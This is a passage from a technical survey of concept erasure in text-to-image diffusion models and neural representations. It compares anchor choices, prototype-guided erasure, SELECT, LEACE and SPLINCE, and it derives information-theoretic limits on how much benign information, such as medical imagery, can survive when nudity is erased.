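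Chen and colleagues' keyword experiment gives some support for this. Steering Stable Diffusion away from "weapons" removed all the unsafe images from "weapons" prompts, but none from "fight" prompts and only 13% from "violence" prompts. Steering away from "blood" also removed none of the "fight" images. The samples were small, but the results are consistent with each word covering one form of violence.

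Horror is worse. A dim corridor, fog and an old doll can make a frightening picture, and so can many scenes that contain none of them. Chen and colleagues point out that nudity and violence usually involve concrete things such as body parts or blood, while mood, atmosphere and symbols carry horror. Their results on I2P show how much this matters. Each figure is the share of images with that theme that the method removed, when the team gave it a short list of keywords:

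| Method | Nudity | Violence | Horror |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-Max | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| AdvUnlearn | 82% | 78% | 44% |
| UCE | 49% | 41% | 11% |
| ESD-x | 48% | 35% | 17% |
| ESD-u | 72% | 15% | 7% |

All four fine-tuning and closed-form methods did worst on horror. SLD-Max did much better, possibly because it uses the model's broad representation of the word at every denoising step. However, its strong steering also lowers image quality.

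Cai and colleagues' method, prototype-guided erasure, handles alternatives by learning a separate description of each:

1. The researchers write 400 prompts that contain the target, and a counterpart of each that keeps the setting and leaves the target out. An artistic nude in a dressing room becomes a person in casual clothing in the same room.
2. Stable Diffusion generates four images for each prompt, with the same starting noise for both members of a pair so that they differ in little except the target.
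3. CLIP turns each image into a vector. Subtracting the vectors of the counterparts cancels much of what the two share, such as the room and the person, and leaves mainly the effect of the target.
4. A clustering algorithm sorts these differences into 16 groups and takes the centre of each as a prototype.
5. An optimiser finds an artificial prompt for each prototype, so that the image generator can use it.
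6. When a user's prompt arrives, the software picks the most similar prototype. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it pushes the image away from that prototype; otherwise it leaves generation alone.

To push the image away, the software subtracts one more term from the guided prediction defined earlier, where *p* is the chosen prototype and β sets the strength:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}_{\text{new}} = \tilde{\epsilon} - \beta\,[\epsilon(z_t,p,t)-\epsilon(z_t,t)]$$

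On Stable Diffusion 1.4, an automatic detector called Q16 flagged 40.1% of the images from I2P's violence prompts as inappropriate without the prototypes and 5.8% with them. For sexual prompts, the rate fell from 54.5% to 1.7%. Q16 still flagged 10.1% of the images from "shocking" prompts, the category closest to horror in this test, and two older methods did slightly better there. The technique also works on newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, where it cut the success rate of three sets of adversarial nudity prompts from 60–72% to 8–31%.

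Cai and colleagues tried between one and 128 prototypes for sexual content. Erasure became much stronger at 16, but images also matched their prompts least well at that number. This fits the idea that broad concepts need several descriptions, and that using several reduces quality somewhat. The full method disturbed ordinary images more than ESD did, with an FID of 45.1 against 33.3.

Some prototypes also lie close to harmless subjects. To interpret the prototypes, the researchers looked for the vocabulary words closest to each. For violence, one prototype lay near "stadiums", "cheerleader" and "kickoff", another near "muaythai", and a third near "protester" and "riots". For sexual content, the nearest words included "wrestlers", "swimmer" and "sculpted", and one prototype seemed to represent artistic black-and-white nude photography. The similarities are weak, mostly between 0.1 and 0.2,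 so no single word means much, but contact sport, protest, swimming and sculpture are the neighbours one would expect. Covering more kinds of violence brings the erasure closer to rugby matches and peaceful marches. The threshold should protect many such prompts, but the team did not test images of sport or protest separately.

Han, Ge and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *GrOCE* that changing "violence" in a model can also change related meanings such as conflict, action or even intensity, though they don't measure this. Their method treats a target as a cluster of related words and deletes those words from a prompt, which raises the same question of how far the cluster should extend.

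### Telling a method where to stop

Most erasure methods need a description of the target, and the form of the description affects what else they remove. Text is easy to write but may miss paraphrases. Images cover more, but each one shows a whole scene. *Beyond Text Prompts* warns that a model edited with reference images may pick up their shapes, poses and settings and then suppress harmless things that look similar, such as cameras when the target is guns. Matched pairs of images, such as those in prototype-guided erasure, are more informative than text or single images because the two images share nearly everything except the part to be removed.

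A description of the target doesn't settle where to stop. That depends on the anchor and the retain set, which a common form of the training objective combines:

$$\min_{\theta'}\; \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c)-\epsilon_{\theta}(a)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{r\in R}\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(r)-\epsilon_{\theta}(r)\rVert^2$$

The first term trains the edited model to respond to the target *c* as the original responded to the anchor *a*. The second penalises any change to the concepts in the retain set *R*.

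For a linear edit of the cross-attention weights, some short algebra shows how the two choices interact. Let the edit add a matrix Δ to the weights *W*. To turn the target into the anchor, it must satisfy Δ*c* = *W*(*a* − *c*). To leave a neighbour *n* untouched, it must satisfy Δ*n* = 0. Subtracting gives Δ(*c* − *n*) = *W*(*a* − *c*), and therefore

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert W(a-c)\rVert}{\lVert c-n\rVert}$$

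where ‖Δ‖ is the most that Δ can stretch any vector. The weights have to change more if the anchor's output is far from the target's, and also if the protected neighbour is very close to the target. Larger changes put everything outside the retain set at greater risk. This suggests choosing a nearby anchor, and it shows that listing close neighbours to protect has a price.

### Seven kinds of anchor

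Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested anchors directly in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, where they call the anchor the "target concept". They chose 25 concepts that a standard image classifier can recognise, in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. To measure how well a model could draw a concept, they generated 500 images of it and counted how many had the correct label among the classifier's top five guesses. They measured damage to a concept as the fall in this count after they erased another concept.

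When the team used the empty prompt as the anchor, erasing a concept mostly damaged similar ones. Erasing English springers, for example, made the model worse at drawing other dogs but not vehicles. The damage was also asymmetric, since erasing one concept could harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. Whatever the team erased, the model got worse at drawing oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for church bells), which it had drawn poorly from the start. Erasing "nudity" or "gun" had little effect on the 25 concepts, but none of them is a body or looks much like a weapon, so this is weak evidence that the erasures were harmless.

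The researchers then erased one concept in each group seven times, with a different anchor each time:

- A synonym caused the least damage but barely erased the target.
- Two closely related concepts that weren't synonyms, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer, preserved the other concepts best among the anchors that worked. This held in all five groups.
- The general category ("dog") still damaged the neighbours, and in some groups also erased the target a little less well.
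- Two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt did about equally badly at preserving neighbours.

The results for the general category are the most surprising, because replacing a breed with "dog" seems like the natural choice. Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed the same pattern.

Adaptive Guided Erasure, a method from Bui and colleagues, searches for an anchor during training. At each step it looks among the 100 vocabulary entries closest to the target for an anchor, or a mixture of several, that makes two quantities large. The first is the gap between the anchor's output and the edited model's output for the target, which rules out synonyms. The second is how much the edit changes the model's output for the anchor itself, which favours close relatives of the target. The method then adjusts the model to make both quantities small. After it erased five of ten object classes from Stable Diffusion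 1.4, the classifier still recognised 95.6% of images of the other five, compared with 97.6% before. The figure was 56.1% after erasure with ESD and 49.5% with UCE.

For "nudity", the search passed through "Model", "Drawing" and "Toy", which were all strongly related to nudity and to feet, but less strongly to breasts and genitalia. NudeNet then found exposed body parts in 1.53% of images from I2P prompts, compared with 2.36% for ESD, and more feet remained than with ESD or UCE. This is the desired selectivity, but the experiment's only broader check on preservation was FID on everyday photographs.

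### SELECT and the boundary it draws

In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the anchor and the retain set together as a boundary. They draw both from what they call sibling exclusive concepts, which share the target's parent category but can't be the same thing as the target. If the target is a corgi, a dachshund qualifies, but "Welsh corgi" is too close and "banana" is too far away.

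In a controlled experiment, the team erased ten targets, including a cat, a knife and the Eiffel Tower, and varied only the anchor. Suppression is the fractional drop in the model's response to the target, and neighbour damage is the same drop for concepts close to it:

| Anchor type | Suppression | Neighbour damage | Damage per unit of suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps the target | 0.042 | 0.014 | 0.33 |
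| Looks similar | 0.101 | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| General or empty | 0.129 | 0.026 | 0.20 |
| Sibling | 0.155 | 0.023 | 0.15 |
| Far and unrelated | 0.253 | 0.045 | 0.18 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Siblings score best, which agrees with Bui and colleagues, but their lead over distant anchors is modest. An engineer who cared mostly about suppression might choose a distant anchor.

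Zhang and colleagues also traced which cross-attention layers were responsible for an erasure. A single layer accounted for an average of 72% of the effect for celebrities and 26% for objects. Concepts whose effect was spread across more layers tended to be harder to erase across different anchors, and the effect was more spread out for "dog" than for "corgi". Broad targets such as violence may therefore be especially sensitive to the choice of anchor, but the tracing covered only objects, celebrities and artists' styles.

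SELECT automates the choice in three steps. First, a language model proposes siblings. Next, a second model fills in blanks in sentences such as "*x* often appears with ___", and the software discards candidates that bring up the same associations as the target. This step matters for parts of violence because, after "blood" is erased, a prompt with the words "red", "wound" and "stain" can still produce something like a bloodstain. Finally, the software substitutes each remaining candidate into ordinary prompts and measures how natural the sentences sound. The best candidate becomes the anchor, and the next best join the retain set.

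In a test that used the editing method SPEED to remove nine objects and characters, a classifier still recognised the target in 46% of images when the anchor was the empty prompt, 36% when it was "ground" and 0.5% with SELECT. Recognition of neighbouring concepts stayed at 91–93% in all three cases. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the SELECT run protected close neighbours and the other two protected random concepts.

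For nudity, the researchers kept the person and the activity and replaced the missing clothes. Their anchors were "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves" and, for sexual content, a gardener planting flowers in a park. They compared these with the empty prompt and "a person wearing clothes", using images from I2P prompts. The table groups their NudeNet counts in the same way as Chen and colleagues did, and GRD is a calculation from those counts:

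| Method and anchor | Breasts, buttocks, genitalia | Feet, armpits, bellies | GRD | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 336 | 311 | – | – |
| SPEED, empty prompt | 136 | 129 | +1.0% | 40.85 |
| SPEED, clothed person | 42 | 33 | −1.9% | 25.77 |
| SPEED, gardener | 9 | 6 | −0.7% | 31.55 |
| MACE, clothed person | 32 | 48 | +5.9% | 9.20 |
| MACE, gardener | 11 | 22 | +3.8% | 14.28 |

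Using the gardener removes the most nudity, but it also removes nearly all other bare body parts. Zhang and colleagues count the loss of feet and armpits as part of the success. The gardener also gives a worse FID than the plain clothed person with both methods, so SELECT's advantage on objects carries over to nudity only for suppression.

A more basic problem is that SELECT draws its boundary between nude and clothed, while people who want to keep art and medicine need one between harmful and harmless nudes. The ten candidate siblings that the team lists for nudity include a firefighter in full gear, a beekeeper and a scuba diver, and all of them are fully dressed. An anatomical drawing is also closely related to a pornographic photograph, but it could never qualify as a sibling because it shares nudity, the attribute that the method treats as defining. A retain set made of these siblings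 would protect concepts such as beekeepers and firefighters, which removing nudity was unlikely to damage.

### Three anchors and a life-drawing class

Suppose an engineer erases "nude" by editing the cross-attention weights, and a user then asks for "a life-drawing class sketching a nude model". As with the closed-form edits described earlier, each word moves in the direction *W*(*a* − *c*), in proportion to its overlap with "nude". "Nude" itself moves nearly all the way to the anchor, and "life-drawing" probably moves somewhat. The three obvious anchors should therefore give different pictures.

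With "clothed person", the direction is roughly "add clothes". The easels, students and platform should remain, but the life model is now dressed. The picture is coherent but useless for teaching anatomy. A request for "a life-drawing class" that doesn't mention nudity may also produce a dressed life model.

Using "person" as the anchor removes the word's contribution without adding clothes, so the rest of the prompt determines whether the figure is dressed. A person in an office would almost certainly be dressed, but in a life-drawing class the easels and the pose still suggest a nude, and the model may well draw one. Of the three anchors, "person" is probably the best for the art student and the worst for whoever ordered the erasure. The poor results from replacing a dog breed with "dog" also count against "person".

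The empty prompt removes the person along with the nudity. The figure on the platform may become vague or disappear, and related words such as "torso" may lose some of their meaning. The SPEED results partly fit this prediction. The empty prompt left three times as many sensitive body parts visible as "a person wearing clothes" did, and it did far more damage to everyday images. The experiment did not include "person" alone or a life-drawing class, so the rest of the prediction is untested.

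The engineer could add "a nude model in a life-drawing class" to the retain set. But its vector for "nude" is close to the vector being erased, so ‖*c* − *n*‖ is small and the weights have to change a lot. If the edit succeeds anyway, users can still get a nude by mentioning a life-drawing class.

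## Concepts that occur together in the data

Two labels are entangled by correlation if knowing one changes the odds of the other. For example, if most of the nudes in a dataset are anatomy plates with plain white backgrounds, a white background becomes evidence that an image shows a bare body, even though the background is not part of nudity. This entanglement is a property of the data, so it exists before anyone trains a network.

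An invented set of 100 images keeps the arithmetic easy:

| | Medical | Not medical |
|---|---|---|
| Nude | 40 | 10 |
| Clothed | 10 | 40 |

An image has an 80% chance of being medical if it shows a nude and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Someone who knows only whether an image shows a nude can therefore correctly guess whether it is medical 80% of the time.

Information theory measures this in bits. Let *A* be the label "nude" and *Y* the label "medical". The entropy *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Y*, which is 1 bit here because half the images are medical. The conditional entropy *H*(*Y*|*A*) is the uncertainty that remains once *A* is known, about 0.72 bits. The difference is the mutual information, the amount that each label reveals about the other:

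$$I(Y;A) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid A) \approx 1 - 0.72 = 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

An engineer who removes every trace of nudity from a model's activations must also remove any part of the "medical" concept that predicts nudity. How much of "medical" is lost depends on how thorough the erasure must be. Researchers have mostly studied this problem with gender and profession, or with medical records, so none of the experiments below erased nudity or violence.

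### Hiding a concept from linear classifiers

The most modest goal is to prevent linear probes from detecting the concept. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activation. Equal averages are enough because a linear classifier's average score on the nude images equals its score on their average activation, and the same holds for the clothed images. If the two average activations are equal, so are the average scores. For the usual (convex) training losses, any remaining spread in the scores can't reduce the loss, so the classifier can do no better than ignore the activation.

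LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal in three steps:

1. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, which statisticians call whitening.
2. It removes the directions that correlate with the concept. For a yes-or-no concept there is only one.
3. It undoes the rescaling.

As a formula, with *W* for the whitening, *W*⁺ for its reversal, μ for the average activation and *P* for the projection onto the directions to be removed:

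$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x-\mu)$$

Of all the linear edits (plus a constant) that equalise the averages, this one moves the activations least, in mean squared distance.

Belrose and colleagues removed gender from the language model BERT's activations on short biographies. Linear classifiers could then do no better than guess the person's gender, while accuracy at predicting the profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. However, when the team retrained the profession classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose again to 0.158.

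A small edit isn't necessarily a harmless one. As *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) points out, LEACE guarantees linear unpredictability and minimal distortion, not the preservation of every other task. The example of the 100 images shows where the damage comes from. Suppose nudity adds a vector *u* to an activation and a medical setting adds a vector *m*. Of the nude images 80% are medical, against 20% of the clothed ones, so the difference between the two averages is

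$$u + (0.8-0.2)\,m = u + 0.6\,m$$

LEACE deletes this combined direction, so it removes some of the "medical" concept even if *u* and *m* are perpendicular and the network stores the two concepts separately.

### Nude medical images lose most

The damage isn't spread evenly over the medical images. Take a linear score that is 1 for every medical image and 0 for every other image. It averages 0.8 on the nudes and 0.2 on the clothed images, so it gives nudity away, and LEACE cannot leave it as it is. To equalise the averages while keeping a gap of 1 between medical and non-medical images within each group, the eraser has to lower the score of every nude by 0.6 relative to the clothed images:

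| Image | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Clothed, medical | 1 | 1 |
| Nude, medical | 1 | 0.4 |
| Clothed, not medical | 0 | 0 |
| Nude, not medical | 0 | −0.6 |

Both groups now average 0.2. But the anatomy plate, the image most worth protecting, has moved more than halfway towards the non-medical images. Nudity can also still be detected among the medical images, where nudes score 0.4 and the others score 1.

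*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem in this example arises whenever two labels are correlated. Erasing the harmful concept either removes the linear signal for the benign label or leaves the harmful concept linearly readable in at least one of the groups that the benign label defines.

They tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays. The benign task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the tube that doctors insert to treat one. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, a stronger correlation than in the 100 images. The figures below are AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The last column shows how well an attacker who knows the diagnosis can still detect the tube. TC-LEACE is a variant that He and colleagues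 propose.

| Activations | Collapsed lung, linear classifier | Collapsed lung, small neural network | Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.870 |
| After LEACE | 0.731 | 0.897 | 0.771 |
| After TC-LEACE | 0.865 | 0.903 | 0.767 |

Before LEACE, the linear classifier detected collapsed lungs more easily in patients with a tube than in those without one. Afterwards the reverse was true, as the invented scores would suggest. The neural network's performance fell only slightly, because LEACE had made most of the information about the diagnosis unusable by linear classifiers without removing it.

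TC-LEACE removes the tube's effect separately within each diagnosis and keeps the correlation between tube and diagnosis. This recovers most of the loss without making tubes easier to detect. It suits a hospital that accepts that treatment can be partly inferred from diagnosis, but the equivalent for nudity would hide the difference between nude and clothed medical images, which a medical illustrator needs.

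The amount of damage depends on how strongly the concepts are correlated. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, such as smiling and high cheekbones, most of them weakly correlated. Most of the damage was in comparisons between images that differed in the erased attribute. In those comparisons, the linear classifier's average loss was only 0.011–0.014, but it was 0.031–0.039 in the most strongly correlated third of the pairs.

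### Keeping a chosen benign label

LEACE has no information about which benign labels an engineer cares about. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, added one. Their method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version), looks for the smallest edit *P* that satisfies two conditions:

$$P\,\Sigma_{xz} = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\,\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{xy}$$

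Σ*xz* is the covariance between the activations and the concept to erase, and Σ*xy* is their covariance with the benign label. For the labels "nude" and "medical", the first condition removes the difference between the average nude and clothed activations, while the second preserves the difference between the average medical and non-medical activations.

An edit can satisfy both conditions as long as these two differences don't point in the same direction. In the example with vectors *u* and *m*, the differences are *u* + 0.6*m* and *m* + 0.6*u*, so an edit can remove one and keep the other. If the correlation were perfect, both would be *u* + *m*, and no edit could satisfy both conditions.

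The result that He and colleagues proved also applies to SPLINCE. SPLINCE keeps the linear signal for "medical", so nudity must remain linearly readable within at least one of the two groups.

The choice between SPLINCE and LEACE may also make no difference. Holstege and colleagues proved that a new linear classifier trained on the edited activations, without penalising large weights, makes the same predictions after either edit. Both edits delete the same direction, and a reversible linear map converts what remains after one into what remains after the other, so the new classifier can compensate. On the chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that the two differed by at most 0.009 for retrained linear classifiers.

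The choice of edit does matter if the training penalises large weights, or if nobody retrains the layers that come after the edit. The second case is the relevant one for a finished image generator. Holstege and colleagues tested it on language models, where they removed gender stereotypes about professions (plumbers are men) and tried to keep facts about words (a waiter is a man, a waitress isn't). The table shows how much the odds of "he" over "she" multiply when a profession's score on either scale rises by one unit, so a value of 1 means no influence:

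| Model and edit | Stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B, LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B, SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B, SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both edits nearly eliminate the stereotype. SPLINCE keeps more of the factual influence, though that influence grew by half in one model and fell by almost a third in the other. SPLINCE also changed how glasses appeared when the team erased smiling from the raw pixels of face photographs in which smiling and glasses usually went together. It tended to darken the area around the eyes of people who wore glasses and to lighten it for people who didn't. That helps a classifier find the glasses, but the picture no longer looks like the original. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in a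 network's middle layers.

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, turn this kind of damage into a measure of entanglement. They score how readable a benign concept *j* is, apply LEACE to another concept *i*, and score *j* again:

$$r_{i\to j} = 1 - \frac{\text{readability of } j \text{ after erasing } i}{\text{readability of } j \text{ before}}$$

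A value of 0 means no damage and 1 means that *j* has become unreadable. Pont and Garth adjust the activations to lower this value before they erase anything. Across their datasets, this adjustment raised accuracy on the worst-affected group of examples by about 22 points on average, with similar leakage. The measure doesn't distinguish between correlated data and overlapping storage in the network, because either can make *j* less readable.

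### Classifiers that aren't linear

Two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. If the nudes lay in a ring around the clothed images, a circle could separate them but a straight line could not. Such nonlinear differences are common in practice. On the face photographs, after LEACE, linear attackers reached an AUROC of 0.538–0.554 on new images, while small neural networks reached 0.863–0.903. An image generator is a large nonlinear network, so its later layers may well be able to use what LEACE leaves behind.

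Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the engineer knows in detail how the data arose. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still described the problem as largely open. There has been progress since:

- Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, reshape the activations gradually and track how much of the benign task each step costs. Their method, Obliviator, cost less on more capable language models, whose activations separated the concepts better.
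- Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, restrict each edit to directions in which natural activations vary. Their strongest version gave the best results so far on nonlinear erasure, in a study of 119 settings that included 40 attributes of face photographs.
- *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives guarantees against nonlinear classifiers for a network that learns to make its activations independent of the concept and still reconstruct the originals.

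Better methods can reduce avoidable damage. They can't beat a limit that comes from the data.

### The limit on perfect erasure

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, derive such a limit. Let *X* be the original representation and *Z* the erased one. Erasure is perfect if *I*(*Z*;*A*) = 0, which means that no classifier of any kind can learn anything about the concept from *Z*. What survives of *X* is then at most

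$$I(Z;X) \le H(X\mid A)$$

The proof takes two steps. A standard identity splits the surviving information into three terms:

$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X\mid A) - I(Z;A\mid X)$$

The first term on the right is zero because the erasure is perfect. The last term is zero because the eraser uses only *X*, so *Z* provides no further information about *A* once *X* is known. That leaves *I*(*Z*;*X*|*A*), which can't exceed *H*(*X*|*A*).

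Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also assume that *X*, *Z* and *A* take finitely many values, that *X* has more possible values than *A*, and that each value of *X* occurs with only one value of *A*, a condition they call disjoint supports. The proof of the bound doesn't use disjoint supports, but their method for reaching the bound does. The condition is reasonable if "nude" means visible body parts. It fails if the concept is harm and harm depends on consent, because the same intimate photograph can then appear in both the harmful and the harmless group.

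Four equally common images illustrate the method: a nude standing, a nude sitting, a clothed person standing and a clothed person sitting. Identifying one of them takes 2 bits. The eraser maps both standing figures to one value and both sitting figures to another. This removes the information about nudity and keeps the pose, leaving 1 bit, which equals *H*(*X*|*A*).

This works because the nude and clothed groups match one to one. If one group contains more variety, or its images occur with different frequencies, the method has to pair images partly at random and falls short of the bound. In tests on synthetic data, it reached the bound only when the groups matched. With real data, the researchers first have to estimate how activations are distributed in a space of many dimensions, which is difficult with few examples.

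An engineer might accept a little leakage in return for keeping more. The erasure funnel ε(*u*) is the least information about *A* that any eraser must leak if it keeps at least *u* bits about *X*. Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, supplied the bounds on it:

$$\max\{0,\; u - H(X\mid A)\} \;\le\; \epsilon(u) \;\le\; \frac{u\, I(A;X)}{H(X)}$$

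The left-hand side is a lower bound on how much leaks about the concept. It is zero until *u* reaches *H*(*X*|*A*), then rises by one bit for every extra bit kept. The right-hand side is the leakage from a crude eraser that sometimes passes *X* on unchanged and otherwise sends a blank. For the four images, the best eraser that keeps 1.5 of the 2 bits leaks between 0.5 and 0.75 bits about nudity.

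### How much of "medical" can survive

These bounds concern everything in *X*, but someone who wants to protect medical images cares about one benign label. The same reasoning gives a limit for it:

$$I(Z;Y) \;\le\; I(Z;Y,A) \;=\; I(Z;A) + I(Z;Y\mid A) \;=\; I(Z;Y\mid A) \;\le\; H(Y\mid A)$$

The first step holds because *Z* can't reveal less about two labels together than about one of them. The term *I*(*Z*;*A*) then drops out because the erasure is perfect. In the set of 100 images, the limit is

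$$H(Y\mid A) = -0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

So at most 0.72 of the original 1 bit about "medical" can survive the perfect erasure of "nude", whatever the network or method.

The true maximum is lower. Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, showed how to find the most information that can survive under exact independence by solving a linear program. Applied to an eraser that can see both labels, the same approach gives only 0.4 bits. The best eraser sorts the images into three groups and reveals only the group:

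| Group | Nude images | Clothed images | What the group reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 medical | 10 medical | Medical |
| 2 | 10 not medical | 10 not medical | Not medical |
| 3 | 30 medical | 30 not medical | Nothing |

Half the images in every group are nude, so knowing an image's group doesn't help predict whether it is nude. But 60 of the 100 images end up in the third group, where an image is equally likely to be medical or not. The eraser can preserve some information about "medical" only because it has both labels. If it had only the medical label, it would have to discard everything, since any information about "medical" would also be information about "nude". *Information-Theoretic Privacy-Preserving Schemes Based On Perfect Privacy* (2023) makes this distinction explicit.

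Research on fair classifiers has produced a version of this limit in terms of errors. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a lower bound on a fair classifier's combined error over two groups when a property is more common in one than in the other. According to *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), at least one group's error rate must be half the difference in the property's frequency or more. Here the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so a fair classifier must get at least 30% of either the nudes or the clothed images wrong. The groups are the same size and their error rates add up to at least 0.6, so overall accuracy can't exceed 70%, compared with 80% from guessing by nudity alone.

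The cost rises steadily with the correlation. The table keeps 50 nude and 50 clothed images and varies how many of each are medical:

| Medical among nude / clothed | Limit *H*(*Y*∣*A*) | Most that can survive | Best accuracy on "medical" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| 30 / 20 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 40 / 10 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 70% |
| 45 / 5 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 50 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

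### Whether the limits apply to a generator

All these results concern what someone can read from a representation, whereas an engineer who erases nudity from an image generator usually wants it to stop producing nudes. A generator that drew a nude for a random half of all prompts would satisfy *I*(*Z*;*A*) = 0, because its pictures would contain no information about which prompts had asked for one, but it would be useless as an erasure. A generator can also detect a request for nudity and still draw a clothed figure, an ability that Safe Latent Diffusion depends on.

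This objection is mostly right. If a generator never draws a nude, its pictures can't differ in whether they are nude, so the correlation no longer limits how clearly they can differ in whether they are medical. The generator could draw the 50 clothed images exactly as before. It would still lose 40 of the 50 medical ones, and the medical share of its pictures would fall from 50% to 20% unless the engineer replaced the missing nudes with clothed patients. But that loss comes from deciding to forbid every nude, including the medical ones. (Generators face a separate limit when prompts for the target and for a neighbour produce overlapping activations.)

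The limits do apply when an engineer edits text vectors or activations so that later layers can't detect the concept. Belrose and colleagues justify this approach by noting that a model's output can't contain more information about a concept than its hidden states do. If the hidden states contain none, the model can't respond to a request for nudity. Most engineers don't need a guarantee this strong, and the limits show what they would give up to get it.

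Linear erasure can also change what a deep network produces. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE at every layer of several language models to remove parts of speech, such as noun and verb. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing randomly chosen directions left it at 0.69. An older method with the same linear guarantee raised it to 3.24, so the choice of edit mattered a great deal without retraining. Parts of speech affect almost every word, though, and the team wants tests on much narrower concepts.

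For a generator, an engineer can also avoid much of the harm from correlation by fitting the eraser to a balanced set of images, with the same share of medical images among the nudes as among the clothed. The difference between the two averages is then *u* instead of *u* + 0.6*m*, and the first row of the last table applies. On ordinary prompts, "medical" would still be correlated with nudity, but a generator's eraser doesn't need to remove that correlation. The difficulty is finding enough examples of the rare combinations. In the chest X-rays, He and colleagues had only about 100 images per fit that showed a tube without a collapsed lung, too few to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions reliably. Balancing also doesn't remove any overlap between *u* and *m* inside the network, which may exist even when the labels are independent.

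## Concepts that share neurons and directions

A network can entangle two concepts that have no parts in common and never appear in the same picture, because it has a limited number of neurons and training may use the same ones for both. Suppose one neuron in an image generator responds to both bare torsos and suspension bridges. An engineer who switches it off to suppress nudity also makes the generator worse at drawing bridges. The engineer would have no reason to include bridges in the retain set, and balancing the training images wouldn't help, because nudity and bridges were never correlated in them.

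### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is a single entry of the activation in a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. One such function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds the condition that changing the neuron's activation must also change the model's behaviour on each of those concepts. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the earliest mention of polysemanticity in machine learning to a 2016 paper.

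Superposition is a property of features and their directions, not of single neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe it as representing more features than the activation has dimensions. A space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features have to overlap with others. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, gives an exact definition. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

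- The direction of every feature in the set overlaps with that of at least one other (their inner product isn't zero).
- A single decoder can recover the value of every feature from the activation, to within a chosen tolerance.

The second condition rules out trivial cases. A network could represent a thousand features with the same direction, but it would then be impossible to tell them apart.

The smallest example has two features and one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and the network stores the difference *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. The features point in opposite directions, an arrangement called an antipodal pair. A ReLU decoder recovers the first feature as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*). It fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and *h* is zero. If *p* is 0.05, both are present in one of every 400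 inputs on average, and the decoder explains about 95% of the variance of each feature. A linear decoder never explains more than half, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues found such arrangements in small networks that they trained to compress a list of features and then restore it. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features occurred. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, in directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Most visual concepts are rare in this sense, since few pictures show a surgeon or a bridge.

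### Mixed neurons without superposition

Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but other things do too, and the cause affects what an engineer can do about it.

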